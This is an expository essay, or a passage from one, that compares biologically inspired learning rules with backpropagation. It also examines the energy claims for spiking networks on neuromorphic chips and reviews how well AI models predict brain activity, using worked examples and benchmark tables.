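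Each weight's update depends only on the activity on one side of the connection and the error on the other, which separate error units can represent. But W_lᵀ appears again in the equation for the activities, so the forward and feedback connections still have to match. Song and colleagues reply that paired connections change by equal amounts, so they stay equal if they start equal. If synapses also decay slowly, initial differences fade. This reduces the weight-transport problem but does not remove it.

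### Equilibrium propagation and forward-forward

Scellier and Bengio introduced equilibrium propagation in 2017 for any system that settles into a state of low energy E. The system first settles with only the input fixed. A weak force of strength β then nudges the output towards the correct answer, and the system settles again. The slope of the cost C with respect to a weight w is approximately

∂C/∂w ≈ (1/β)·[∂E/∂w in the nudged state − ∂E/∂w in the free state]

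In a Hopfield network, a classic model of memory, ∂E/∂w is minus the product of the activities at the two ends of the connection. If that product rises from 0.20 to 0.21 under a nudge of 0.1, the slope is −0.1, so the weight should increase. The connection receives only the changed activity of its two units, never an error signal. But it must compare two states, so the method still needs separate phases, and the network's connections must also be symmetric.

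Predictive coding networks can use this method too. With no target, every error in an ordinary layered network settles to zero, so the free state adds nothing to the update and one nudged state is enough. As β shrinks, the update approaches backpropagation's. Standard predictive coding instead fixes the output at the correct answer, which gives a different update.

Geoffrey Hinton's forward-forward algorithm (2022) drops the backward pass. The network processes real examples and false ones, such as a digit paired with the wrong label, and each layer adjusts its own weights to be more active for the real ones. *The Price of Locality* (2026) examines why the algorithm underperforms backpropagation, and *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling* (2026) warns that artificial datasets make it look more scalable than it is.

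### The 2018 test on ImageNet

Bartunov and colleagues ran the first large comparison. Besides feedback alignment, they tested target propagation, which trains feedback connections to invert each layer and uses them to compute what activity the layer should have had. They avoided convolution in the main comparison because it requires many units to share the same weights, which neurons are not known to do.

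Several of the rules came close to backpropagation's accuracy on MNIST and on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, random guessing gives an error of 99.9%.

| Learning rule | ImageNet error |
|---|---|
| Target propagation, best variant | 98.3% |
| Feedback alignment | 93.1% |
| Backpropagation | 71.4% |
| Backpropagation with convolution | 63.9% |

Bartunov and colleagues chose the networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 to suit target propagation, which gave the rules some advantage. But they could run only a limited search for good settings on ImageNet, and they thought it premature to conclude that target propagation could not work there.

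That caution was sensible, but *Biologically-plausible learning algorithms can scale to large datasets* (2018) reported more hopeful results within months. Etter (2025), in *The brain as a blueprint*, reports that networks trained with feedback connections that share only the sign of the forward weights have in some cases come close to backpropagation's accuracy on ImageNet. In *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), an 18-layer network, ResNet-18, classified 68.5% of ImageNet correctly when trained with a later variant called product feedback alignment, and 69.3% with a modified version, compared with 69.7% for backpropagation. Nobody had reported results for much larger networks.

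### Why depth was hard for predictive coding

*Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks* (Pinchetti, Qi and colleagues, 2024) compared six variants of predictive coding with backpropagation. The table gives the accuracy of the best version of each. The number in a network's name is how many layers it has. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 categories.

| Network | CIFAR-10, predictive coding | CIFAR-10, backpropagation | Tiny ImageNet, predictive coding | Tiny ImageNet, backpropagation |
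|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-5 | 89.5% | 89.4% | 46.4% | 44.9% |
| VGG-7 | 88.4% | 89.9% | 41.2% | 46.1% |
| VGG-9 | 87.2% | 90.0% | 41.6% | 45.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 70.4% | 93.2% | 16.0% | 58.0% |

Predictive coding matched backpropagation in the smallest network. In ResNet-18, where backpropagation did best, it did worst.

One cause is that the error fades as it travels back. Suppose the step size γ is 0.1 and every weight in a long chain of linear units is 1. An output error of 1 moves the last hidden layer by 0.1 in the first step and the layer before it by 0.01 in the second. It first reaches the tenth layer back as a change of one ten-billionth. More steps let the signal build up, but Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025), in *μPC*, found that settling gets harder as networks grow. The energy becomes very steep in some directions and almost flat in others. Steps must be small enough for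 the steep directions, so progress along the flat ones is extremely slow. The researchers also found that activity fades or explodes on the way forward, a problem that networks trained by backpropagation share.

Innocenti and colleagues' method, μPC, addresses only the forward problem. It multiplies the hidden weights by 1/√(N·L), where N is the number of units in a layer and L is the number of layers. With 512 units per layer and 128 layers, this divides the weights by 256. The scaling was enough to train networks of up to 128 layers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with accuracy competitive with earlier benchmarks. Neither task needs nearly that many layers, so the advance was in training such deep networks at all. They also proved that a simplified linear version of μPC turns into backpropagation in some conditions. *Error Highways* (2026) reports another way to train very deep predictive coding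 networks.

### Results from 2026

Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, were the first to apply either method to full-size ImageNet. They trained a ten-layer convolutional network by nudging the output both towards and away from the correct answer and comparing the two resulting states. This estimates the slopes more accurately than nudging in one direction, because halving the nudging strength β cuts the approximation error to about a quarter instead of a half.

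| Training method | Correct answer not in top five guesses | Training time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 12.2% | 36 hours |
| Equilibrium propagation, two nudged states | 13.2% | 18 days |
| Equilibrium propagation, one nudged state | 14.0% | 10 days |

This result is very different from 2018's. Equilibrium propagation came within about a percentage point of backpropagation, although it took 12 times as long. Kerjan and colleagues think faster code would help. The near-match is expected in theory, because a weak nudge gives almost the same update as backpropagation. The experiment shows that this approximation holds in a real network, but it gives no reason to expect equilibrium propagation to learn anything better than backpropagation does. As a model of the brain, the network still has the problem of convolution's shared weights, and Kerjan and colleagues note that comparing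 two states is hard to justify in neuroscience.

Salvatori and Forasassi (2026), in *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth*, avoid deep stacks by joining the hidden layers of a shallow network into a loop. The error crosses at most four hidden layers, while the signal can go round many times. Their loop reached 93.5% on CIFAR-10 with 1.5 million parameters, slightly above the 92.5% they quote for an improved form of predictive coding in ResNet-18, a much larger network. The output comes from two layers of the loop. A version that uses only one for output reached 91.4%, and they attribute the difference between the two versions to the architecture, not the learning rule.

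Salvatori and Forasassi also trained small language models with 8.7 million parameters and compared them with the same looped network trained by a non-local method that calculates the slopes directly. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Predictive coding scored 13.0 on simple children's stories and 110.8 on Wikipedia articles, while the non-local method scored 13.3 and 112.6. This is a good matched control, but the models are tiny and predict Wikipedia poorly. Ordinary settling was also too slow, so they replaced it with a calculation of up to 400 steps that uses the curvature of the energy, which seems very different from anything a synapse does.

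*SOLO* (2026) applies local learning to language models with billions of parameters. But engineers also want local rules for practical reasons, such as training parts of a network on different machines, so a local rule is not necessarily a model of the brain.

### Prospective configuration

All of these results measure how closely a local rule can approach backpropagation. Song and colleagues argue for a different goal, because predictive coding can learn better than backpropagation if the output is fixed at the correct answer instead of nudged toward it. In this process, which they call prospective configuration, the activities first settle into roughly the pattern the network should produce after learning, and the weights then change to make that pattern permanent.

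Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an injured ear. In the simplest network, one input feeds one hidden unit, which feeds an output for sound and one for smell, and every weight is 1. Both outputs start at 1. The sound should now be 0 and the smell should stay at 1. With linear units and a learning rate of 0.2, one update gives:

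| | Sound (should be 0) | Smell (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 1 | 1 |
| After backpropagation | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| After prospective configuration | 0.85 | 0.97 |

Backpropagation weakens the weight into the hidden unit, which both outputs share, so the bear partly forgets the salmon. In prospective configuration, the hidden activity first settles at 2/3. That is too low to predict the smell, so an error appears at the smell output and strengthens the weight into that output. The sound prediction changes less in this single update than under backpropagation, but the smell prediction loses much less for each unit of progress on the sound.

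Song and colleagues found advantages over backpropagation in several situations that animals face, tuning the learning rate separately for each rule:

- **Online learning:** the network updated its weights after every single image instead of averaging over a batch.
- **Continual learning:** it alternated between two sets of five clothing categories, with four updates on each at a time and 84 in total.
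- **Changing environments:** the meanings of five of the ten outputs were shuffled every 64 passes through the data.
- **Reinforcement learning:** it learned three classic control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart.

The image tests mostly used Fashion-MNIST and networks with only 32 units in each hidden layer, while the control tasks used two hidden layers of 64 units. The largest test used a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Song and colleagues say they kept the networks small because the best large networks exceed 95% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST whichever learning rule is used. That is a fair reason for choosing a harder test, but it also suggests that the advantage can disappear in larger networks.

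Song and colleagues also found that predictive coding's advantage grew with depth, up to 15 layers, which seems to contradict Pinchetti and colleagues. But Song and colleagues used narrow layers and 60 training images per category, and averaged the error over all of training, which rewards fast learning. Pinchetti and colleagues measured accuracy in much larger convolutional networks. Predictive coding could easily learn faster in Song's tests and still fail in Pinchetti's.

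The comparison also counts weight updates instead of computation. In most of Song and colleagues' tasks, the activities took about 60 steps to settle before each update, and each step involves every layer. Backpropagation could make dozens of updates in the same time. Song and colleagues acknowledge that settling takes a lot of computation, and in the CIFAR-10 test they gave both rules the same number of weight updates.

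### Explaining the brain and improving AI

A learning rule that is slow to simulate could still explain how the brain learns, because neurons could do the settling themselves, all at once. Bartunov and colleagues argue that a model of the brain's learning rule should be able to learn difficult tasks, since people learn many things that evolution never prepared them for. The ImageNet results therefore remove a serious objection to these rules. But several rules can now come close to backpropagation's accuracy, so we can't use accuracy to determine which one the brain uses, if any.

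Behavioural experiments can sometimes distinguish between these learning rules. In one experiment that Song and colleagues analysed, people moved a stick to a target while a force pushed it off course. The force went one way when the background was blue and the other way when it was red. The experimenters then paired the red background with the "blue" force for a single trial. This changed people's movements on later blue trials. In a small network with one hidden unit for each context, backpropagation could not reproduce the change, because the "blue" unit was inactive on the red trial and its outgoing weights stayed the same. In prospective configuration, the familiar force partly activated the "blue" unit during settling, so its weights changed. Other researchers had already explained the data with a more abstract model, and the result does not show that neurons settle in this way. It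 is still better evidence about the brain than another percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet. Recordings of neurons after feedback but before learning would be better still.

On ordinary hardware, a learning rule that matches backpropagation's results but takes 12 times as long to train a network does not improve AI. The survey *Predictive Coding* (2022) found only a few cases where predictive coding clearly beat comparable networks, such as recalling a stored pattern from part of it, and found no industrial use. Such rules could be more useful on chips that need local learning or whose physics settles the network's activity.

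A convincing engineering gain would be lower error than well-tuned backpropagation for the same total computation. If predictive coding trains for 18 days, backpropagation should also get 18 days, possibly with a larger network. Continual learning is the most promising place to look, because Song and colleagues' results there are encouraging and ordinary networks forget earlier tasks. But the control should be backpropagation with the remedies engineers already use, such as replaying stored examples, as DQN did, or training methods that use curvature to account for how weights interact. If prospective configuration still did better on a long series of realistic tasks, and its advantage didn't shrink as the networks grew, engineers would have a good reason to switch.

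## Energy and hardware: where engineers share the brain's constraints

On ordinary hardware, simpler methods often do the same job as brain-like features and learning rules. Chip designers have a stronger reason to look at the brain, because in a chip, as in a brain, every signal uses energy. They are best known for borrowing the spike. Researchers often report large energy savings for spiking networks, but they usually calculate the savings instead of measuring them, and the calculation leaves out much of what a chip does.

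### A spiking unit in five steps

Most spiking networks use some version of the leaky integrate-and-fire model. Each unit keeps a number v, its voltage, and updates it at every time step. In one of the versions that Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, describe, the voltage returns to zero after a spike:

v(t) = λ·v(t−1)·(1 − s(t−1)) + x(t)

Here λ is the fraction of the voltage that remains after each step, and x(t) is the total weight of the inputs that have just spiked. The output s(t) is 1 (a spike) if v(t) reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. For example, a unit might have λ = 0.5, a threshold of 1, and two inputs, A with a weight of 0.8 and B with a weight of 0.5.

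| Step | Input that spikes | Voltage | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | None | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | B | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.7 | 0 |
| 4 | A | 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.15 | 1 |
| 5 | B | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0 |

The two inputs sent four of a possible ten spikes, so the chip adds a weight four times and does nothing the other six times. It also never multiplies a weight by an input, because a spike is always 1. The leak needs a multiplication, but only one per unit at each step, even if the unit has thousands of connections.

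Spikes make training harder because the slope of an all-or-nothing output is zero almost everywhere, which leaves backpropagation with no useful gradient for adjusting the weights. The usual remedy, called a surrogate gradient, keeps the spikes but substitutes the slope of a smooth curve in the backward pass. Engineers can also train an ordinary network and then convert it to a spiking one.

### The 45-nanometre estimate

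The standard energy estimate uses two figures for chips made with a 45-nanometre process. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers and adding the result to a total takes 4.6 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while an addition alone takes 0.9. An ordinary network does one multiply-and-add per connection. If a spiking network runs for T steps and each unit spikes in a fraction r of them, it uses on average

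T × r × 0.9 pJ

per connection. At a firing rate of 0.2, four steps take 0.72 pJ, less than a sixth of the ordinary network's 4.6. With 32 steps the figure is 5.76 pJ, a quarter more than the ordinary network. The two break even at about five spikes per connection, so spikes save energy only if activity is sparse and brief.

In *SpikeBill*, Oh and Lee (2026) looked at 17 recent papers on spiking transformers and language models. Thirteen used this estimate or a close variant, and none reported a measurement on a neuromorphic chip.

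### A fairer opponent

A spiking unit that runs for three steps can send 0, 1, 2 or 3 spikes. If only the number of spikes matters, a conventional network can send the same information as a two-bit number, so comparing the spiking unit with 32-bit arithmetic overstates the energy saving. *SpikeAD* (2026) gives 0.3 pJ for an 8-bit multiply-and-add and 0.1 pJ for an integer addition. With these figures, four steps at a rate of 0.2 spikes per step use 0.08 pJ, so the saving falls from more than sixfold to less than fourfold. At 32 steps, the spiking network uses more than twice as much energy as the 8-bit one.

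Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*, compare each spiking network with a conventional network that has the same structure and weight precision. Each unit in the conventional network outputs a number with just enough bits to count from 0 to T, the number of time steps the spiking network runs. For a five-step spiking network, the matching conventional network uses three-bit outputs.

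### Reading weights and sending spikes

Arithmetic is often the smaller part of a spiking network's energy use. Each time a spike arrives, the chip has to fetch the connection's weight from memory. On Intel's neuromorphic chip Loihi 2, this takes about 26 times as much energy as an addition on a 45-nanometre chip, according to Oh and Lee. The chip also uses energy to carry the spike to every core where it has a target, to make all the cores wait for the slowest one at the end of each step, and simply to stay on (static power). Oh and Lee estimate that three published spiking transformers would use at least 10 to 26 times their reported energy on Loihi 2. These estimates come from simulations, and the simulator's Loihi 2 settings underestimated one published measurement by a factor of at least 11, so the true figures could be even higher.

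We cannot conclude from that which kind of network uses less energy, because the 4.6 pJ for a conventional network also leaves out memory. Yan and colleagues modelled both kinds. Each spike travels as a separate message with its own address, which takes about 3 pJ per hop across the chip's internal network. A steady stream of ordinary numbers needs no addresses and takes about 0.25 pJ per bit, so the twin's three-bit number takes 0.75 pJ to send. A spiking unit that runs for five time steps takes 5 × r × 3 pJ, which is lower only if r is below 5%. When Yan and colleagues include arithmetic and weight reads, and assume that 80% of the twin's outputs are zero, the limit on r is 5.7%.

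They then measured firing rates in real networks and put those rates into the model. These are the results for VGG16, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs.

| Time steps | Firing rate | Spiking accuracy | Twin's accuracy | Spiking energy ÷ twin's energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.5% | 82.1% | 81.7% | 0.99 |
| 4 | 6.4% | 90.7% | 90.9% | 1.03 |
| 5 | 7.1% | 91.8% | 92.2% | 1.41 |
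| 7 | 8.2% | 93.1% | 93.1% | 2.24 |

The spiking network uses less energy than its non-spiking twin only when it runs for three steps. The saving is then 1%, and accuracy is about ten points below what either network can reach. A 15-step spiking version of the language model Llama-2 7B is estimated to use 3.8 times as much energy as its twin. Its spikes are so frequent that sending a 0 or 1 for every unit at every step takes less energy than sending only the spikes, and 15 one-bit messages take 3.75 times as much energy as one four-bit number.

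The limit of 5.7% depends on the energy needed to move data, and it ranges from 3.4% to 10.8% when Yan and colleagues raise or lower that energy by half. If sending a bit as a spike took no more energy than sending it in a steady stream, the spiking VGG16 would use less energy than the conventional version in all 12 cases they tried. A different code, in which each active unit sends a single spike whose timing carries the value, also helps, and the spiking network then uses less energy in seven of the 12 cases.

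Better hardware may therefore give spiking networks an advantage. *Spike-Aware Gradient-Based Mixed-Precision Quantization of Spiking Neural Networks for Vision Applications* (2026) compares simulations of two specialised chips, one for spiking and one for conventional networks, and finds that the spiking chip uses 2.6 to 4.5 times less energy when running image classifiers. The study used one of the designs that Yan and colleagues credit with reducing the overhead of sparse messages. Neither study measured a physical chip.

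### Measurements on Loihi 2

Neuromorphic chips such as Loihi 2 consist of many small cores, each with its own memory, that exchange messages only when they have something to send. Their largest measured advantage here comes from simulating a nervous system. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) reports that Loihi 2 simulated a worm's neurons with about 1/2,200 of the energy the NEURON simulator used on an Nvidia Jetson, a small computer for robots and cameras. Loihi 2 was also 1,211 times faster, which accounts for most of the saving. This is an impressive result for neuroscientists, but it compares different software as well as different chips, and Loihi 2 was designed to simulate neurons.

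Results on engineering tasks depend heavily on how the experimenters run the conventional chip. *Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* (2025) compares Loihi 2 with a conventional chip, the Jetson Orin Nano, at removing noise from speech in real time. Loihi 2 used 1,128 microjoules per time step and the Jetson used 36,528, or 32 times as much. When the Jetson processed ten steps at once, its energy use fell to 3,720 microjoules per step, only 3.3 times as much as Loihi 2. The Jetson also used 32-bit arithmetic, while Loihi 2 used 8-bit weights. But the steps are 8 milliseconds apart, so collecting ten delays the sound by more than 70 milliseconds. The larger ratio may therefore be the relevant one for a hearing aid, and the smaller one for cleaning up a recording.

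Studies also differ in what they count as energy use. *Sigma-Delta Neural Network Conversion on Loihi 2* (2025) compares the power of the Loihi 2 chip alone with that of the whole Jetson system, because the Jetson's tool could not isolate the graphics processor. *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) reports that Loihi 2 used much less dynamic energy, the part that depends on activity, than a GPU, although the GPU was often much faster. Dynamic energy excludes static power, which makes up 58% to 88% of the total in the measured Loihi 2 workloads that Oh and Lee cite.

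Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed comparison for language models in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*. Their model has 370 million parameters and uses only −1, 0 and 1 (times a scaling factor) in its main weight matrices, so additions can replace multiplications. The Loihi 2 figures are estimates from a preliminary implementation. Both transformers on the Jetson used 16-bit arithmetic, and the table shows each at the text length where it was most efficient.

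| Model and chip | Energy per generated token | Energy per token of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 370M model, Loihi 2 | 405 mJ | 3.7 mJ |
| Llama-style 400M transformer, Jetson Orin Nano | 719 mJ | 6.8 mJ |
| Qwen2 500M transformer, Jetson Orin Nano | 785 mJ | 4.4 mJ |
| 370M model, Nvidia H100 | 9,800 mJ | 0.9 mJ |

When generating text, Loihi 2 uses roughly half as much energy as the Jetson and is almost three times as fast. The H100, a data-centre chip, does badly when it generates text for one user at a time but does best when it can process a long prompt in parallel. Data centres normally serve many users at once, which also lets such a chip work in parallel.

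Converting the model to Loihi 2's number format did not reduce its accuracy in tests on a GPU. But the model averages 39.6% on six language benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for a transformer of the same size and 51.1% for the Qwen2 model in the table. Switching from Qwen2 on the Jetson to this model on Loihi 2 would therefore save energy but lower the benchmark average by more than 11 points.

*SpikeMLLM* (2026) cites a later version of this work that uses as little as a tenth of the energy that edge GPUs use. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (Richter, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the best figure for a language model in 2026. Richter and colleagues trained the same kind of model to set small activities to zero, which removed up to 76% of the multiply-and-add operations with little loss of accuracy. They project 37 times the speed and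 a sixteenth of the energy per token of a similar-sized transformer on an edge GPU. The projection starts from measurements of the original model on Loihi 2 and adds the calculated effect of the extra zeros. Loihi 2 can skip a zero wherever it occurs, whereas scattered zeros save a GPU very little because its threads work in lockstep and fetch memory in long blocks.

These language models send numbers with many possible values rather than all-or-nothing spikes, so their results support using local memory and skipping zeros more than they support using spikes.

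### Spiking networks on ordinary devices

Most engineers do not have a neuromorphic chip. In *A modality-aware benchmark reveals when spiking neural networks benefit edge sensing*, Du, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared spiking and conventional networks on seven ordinary devices, including phones, a Raspberry Pi and several Jetsons. When both kinds of network used the same small convolutional design, they were similarly accurate on images, sound, motion and event-camera data, which records only changes in brightness. The spiking networks took between 1.6 and 3.1 times as long and needed more memory, because they run for several steps and must store their neurons' voltages.

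Du and colleagues still report lower energy use, by a factor of 1.27 for ordinary images and up to 29.6 for event-based sensors. The smaller figure is easier to believe than the larger one, which is hard to reconcile with the delay. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a network that takes three times as long and uses a thirtieth of the energy must draw about a ninetieth of the power, which seems implausible for an ordinary processor.

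Spiking networks were clearly more accurate than conventional ones on wireless sensing, where a network recognises gestures or movements from disturbances in radio signals. On the Widar dataset, the best spiking network scored 81.4% and the best conventional one 71.7%. Du and colleagues attribute this to the neurons' leak, which smooths out rapid fluctuations, while the useful information in these signals changes slowly. This is a good example of an inductive bias that suits the data. The next control to try would be a conventional network with a smoothing filter in front of it.

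### SpikingBrain

SpikingBrain is the best-known attempt to use spikes in large language models. Pan and colleagues converted Qwen2.5-7B, a conventional transformer, into two models with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. They replaced most of its attention, the mechanism that relates each word to earlier ones, with forms that need less computation. Then they converted the activity entering each main matrix multiplication into spike counts.

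The more efficient attention caused most of the loss in accuracy. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 65.8% before the spikes were added, compared with 74.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. The spikes and 8-bit weights lowered its average on seven tests by another 1.2 points, and the larger model's by 1.7. The model's best-known speed-up, more than a hundredfold on texts of 4 million tokens, is an extrapolation and comes from the attention, not the spikes.

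Pan and colleagues dropped the leak and let the threshold adapt to the voltage, so a GPU can calculate the spike count in one step. The unit then outputs a small whole number, much like Yan's conventional twin. For neuromorphic hardware, the count becomes a series of spikes that stand for binary digits, so the number 5 (101 in binary) needs two spikes instead of five. Each value needs 1.13 spikes on average. At 0.03 pJ for an 8-bit addition, that comes to 0.034 pJ per value. This is 43 times less than a 16-bit multiply-and-add and 6.8 times less than an 8-bit one.

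Only the second comparison uses matched precision, and both count only arithmetic. Pan and colleagues say the estimate assumes idealised hardware. They ran the models on GPUs from MetaX, a Chinese company, and Nvidia, so they have not yet shown that SpikingBrain's spikes save energy on a real chip.

Its successor gives a more realistic idea of the gain. In *SpikingBrain2.0*, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) converted a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into a 5-billion-parameter one, and spike coding lowered its performance by only 0.69%. In a chip simulation, the spiking version drew 46% to 48% less power than an 8-bit baseline. This saving is useful but much smaller than the 85% the arithmetic had suggested for the first model.

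### Why 20 watts is not a direct target

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, which Riaz compares to a lightbulb in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power*. Intel's Hala Point, a system of 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, draws up to 2,600 watts to run 1.15 billion artificial neurons. That is about 10,000 times as much power per neuron as the brain uses.

Most of this gap comes from speed. Hala Point can perform 380 trillion synaptic operations a second, or about 3,000 for each of its 128 billion synapses, while a neuron in the cortex may fire only about once a second. At full speed, each operation uses about 7 pJ. If the brain has between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion synapses, each carrying one signal a second, it uses between 0.02 and 0.2 pJ per signal. By this rough count, the brain's advantage falls from 10,000 times to between 35 and 350 times.

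Comparisons of work should also use energy rather than power. Suppose a person takes half an hour to write a page and a 700-watt computer takes ten seconds. The person's brain uses 36,000 joules and the computer uses 7,000. A target in watts, such as the company Flourish's goal of 50 watts, means little until someone specifies the task and how quickly the machine must do it.

Of the properties behind the brain's low power, slowness is the least attractive for engineers to copy. A chip that draws 1 watt of static power uses a thousandth of a joule if it finishes in a millisecond, but a joule if it takes a second, so it usually makes more sense to finish quickly and switch off. Slower chips would also need far more parts to do the same work, and those parts have to be manufactured, whereas neurons grow by themselves. The exception is a sensor that spends most of its time waiting. *SpikeMLLM*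 describes Speck, a neuromorphic vision chip that draws 0.42 milliwatts when idle and between 0.7 and 15 milliwatts in typical tasks.

The brain's three-dimensional layout saves energy by keeping connections short, since longer wires take more energy to drive. A fly's brain seems to give up some performance to use less wiring. Chip designers can stack only so many layers of silicon, because heat has to escape from the middle of the stack. The brain spreads its 20 watts through more than a litre of tissue, and blood carries the heat away.

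Keeping memory where the computing happens is the easiest of the brain's properties to copy, and it does not require spikes. IBM's NorthPole chip places memory beside its computing circuits and is up to five times as energy-efficient as an H100 at recognising images, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). A Peking University chip computes inside the memory itself. Chik (2026), in *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'*, reports the chip's speed at modelling brain structures, which does not show how much energy it uses.

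Local memory limits model size because the whole network has to fit on the chips. For this reason, *SpikeToken* (2026) concludes that neuromorphic hardware is not ready for modern language models. At one synapse per parameter, Hala Point can hold a model of up to 128 billion parameters, so a trillion-parameter model would need eight such systems.

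## Do better networks resemble the brain more?

Neuroscientists often apply the fidelity standard to ordinary networks, which engineers built to do a task rather than to copy the brain. For some years this standard seemed to agree with the task standard, because networks that were better at recognising objects were also better at predicting activity in the visual cortex. That relationship no longer holds among the best networks.

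### How researchers score resemblance

Researchers show the same images or sentences to a network and to an animal or person whose brain activity they record. They then try to predict each neuron's response from the activity of one layer of the network:

predicted response = w·z + b

where z lists the activities of the layer's units, and w and b are numbers fitted to part of the data. A layer can have more units than there are images, which makes it easy to fit those images perfectly by accident. Researchers therefore usually penalise large weights, and they always test the predictions on images they left out of the fitting. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses.

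A neuron responds a little differently each time it receives the same input, so even a perfect model could not predict its responses exactly. Researchers estimate the best achievable correlation between predictions and recordings, called the noise ceiling, and divide a network's correlation by it. If the ceiling is 0.8 and the network's correlation is 0.4, its score is 0.5.

This method measures how well a weighted sum of a layer's unit activities predicts a neuron's response. If the response is always the average of two units' activities, the network gets a perfect score for that neuron, even if neither unit alone responds like it.

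### The early trend

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), Yamins, Hong and colleagues recorded from 168 sites in the macaque inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the brain's pathway for recognising objects. They showed the monkeys 5,760 images of animals, cars, faces and other objects at widely varying sizes, positions and angles. They then tested almost 6,000 small convolutional networks on the same images.

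In 2,016 networks with randomly chosen designs, accuracy at categorising the objects correlated at 0.55 with how well the network predicted IT. In 2,043 networks from an automated search for high accuracy, the correlation was 0.78. That search used no brain data, yet its best networks predicted IT as well as those from a third search, which selected networks directly for how well they predicted IT.

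Yamins and colleagues then built a larger network that matched human accuracy on the task. It predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, meaning the variation that is not noise, which was almost twice as much as the best earlier models. They also tested a hypothetical model that is given the category of every object. It predicted IT less well than their network, so accuracy alone is not enough to produce the resemblance, and the layered design also mattered.

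### The break in the trend

Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with modern networks in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*. They tested 104 networks on three sets of IT recordings from Brain-Score, a public benchmark for such comparisons, and 135 networks on newer recordings from two monkeys. In both cases, they found that networks became worse at predicting IT as they became more accurate on ImageNet.

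The evidence that resemblance stopped rising is stronger than the evidence that it declined. In one example from Linsley and colleagues, a small network that scored 74.3% on ImageNet predicted IT as well as a much larger one that scored 84.9%, so the more accurate network showed neither a gain nor a loss in resemblance. The newer recordings also covered only 95 neurons, all from areas that respond strongly to faces, and each monkey saw only 14 images.

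Those images did help to explain the mismatch, because the monkeys saw each one at dozens or hundreds of positions, which showed what parts of it made the neurons respond. The neurons responded to faces, other objects and things that usually accompany faces, while the best-fitting units in highly accurate networks responded strongly to the background. Linsley and colleagues then trained six networks with an extra penalty for relying on different parts of an image than people do. The data on people came from a game in which they marked the important parts. The six networks predicted IT better than any of the others. Because these networks had conventional architectures, Linsley and colleagues blame the mismatch mainly on training.

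Comparing networks that other people trained makes it hard to separate the effects of size, data and design. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, therefore trained more than 600 networks themselves under controlled conditions. They compared them with recordings from IT and three earlier visual areas, and also with behaviour, measured by which objects primates confuse with each other. They fitted these curves to the results:

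neural match = 0.48 − 0.55·C^(−0.16)

behavioural match = 1 − 1.4·C^(−0.06)

where C is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations. The curves give the following scores:

| Training operations | Neural match | Behavioural match |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 10²² | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The last thousandfold increase in compute adds 0.04 to the neural match and 0.21 to the behavioural match. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the scales they tested, so the last row is the least certain. The behavioural match is predicted to become perfect eventually, but on the same curve a score of 0.9 would take about 10³² operations, far more than any training run so far has used.

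Biological design helped most when training data were scarce. CORnet-S, a network with feedback loops modelled on the visual cortex, matched the brain better than the other designs did after training on few images. With more data, the designs converged on similar scores.

### Eight sets of brain recordings

In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) found that the neural match levelled off in all eight datasets they tested as networks and their training data grew. The data came from electrodes in macaques, human brain scans and sensors outside the head, which suggests that the plateau is not a quirk of a few old recordings. More accurate networks still tended to score slightly higher, which is further reason to doubt that better networks are getting worse as models of the brain in general.

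The plateau also comes partly from the measurement, because the score depends on how researchers connect the network to the recordings. Gokce and colleagues found that fitting the weights w on more images raised the score steadily, and by more than anything else they varied. For four of the datasets, their curves predict a perfect score with enough images. Replacing the simple weighted sum with a small attention network, shared between animals, raised the score on one macaque dataset from 0.80 to 0.85 without changing the vision network.

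### Language models

Language models show a similar plateau, but it comes very early in training. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models from the Pythia family with recordings from the language network, a set of brain areas that respond to language but hardly at all to music or arithmetic. The models had 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and each was tested at 34 points during training. The match barely changed over the first 128 million tokens (words or parts of words), rose sharply until about 8 billion, and then stayed level up to 300 billion. Larger models did not reliably match better when compared using the same number of units from each.

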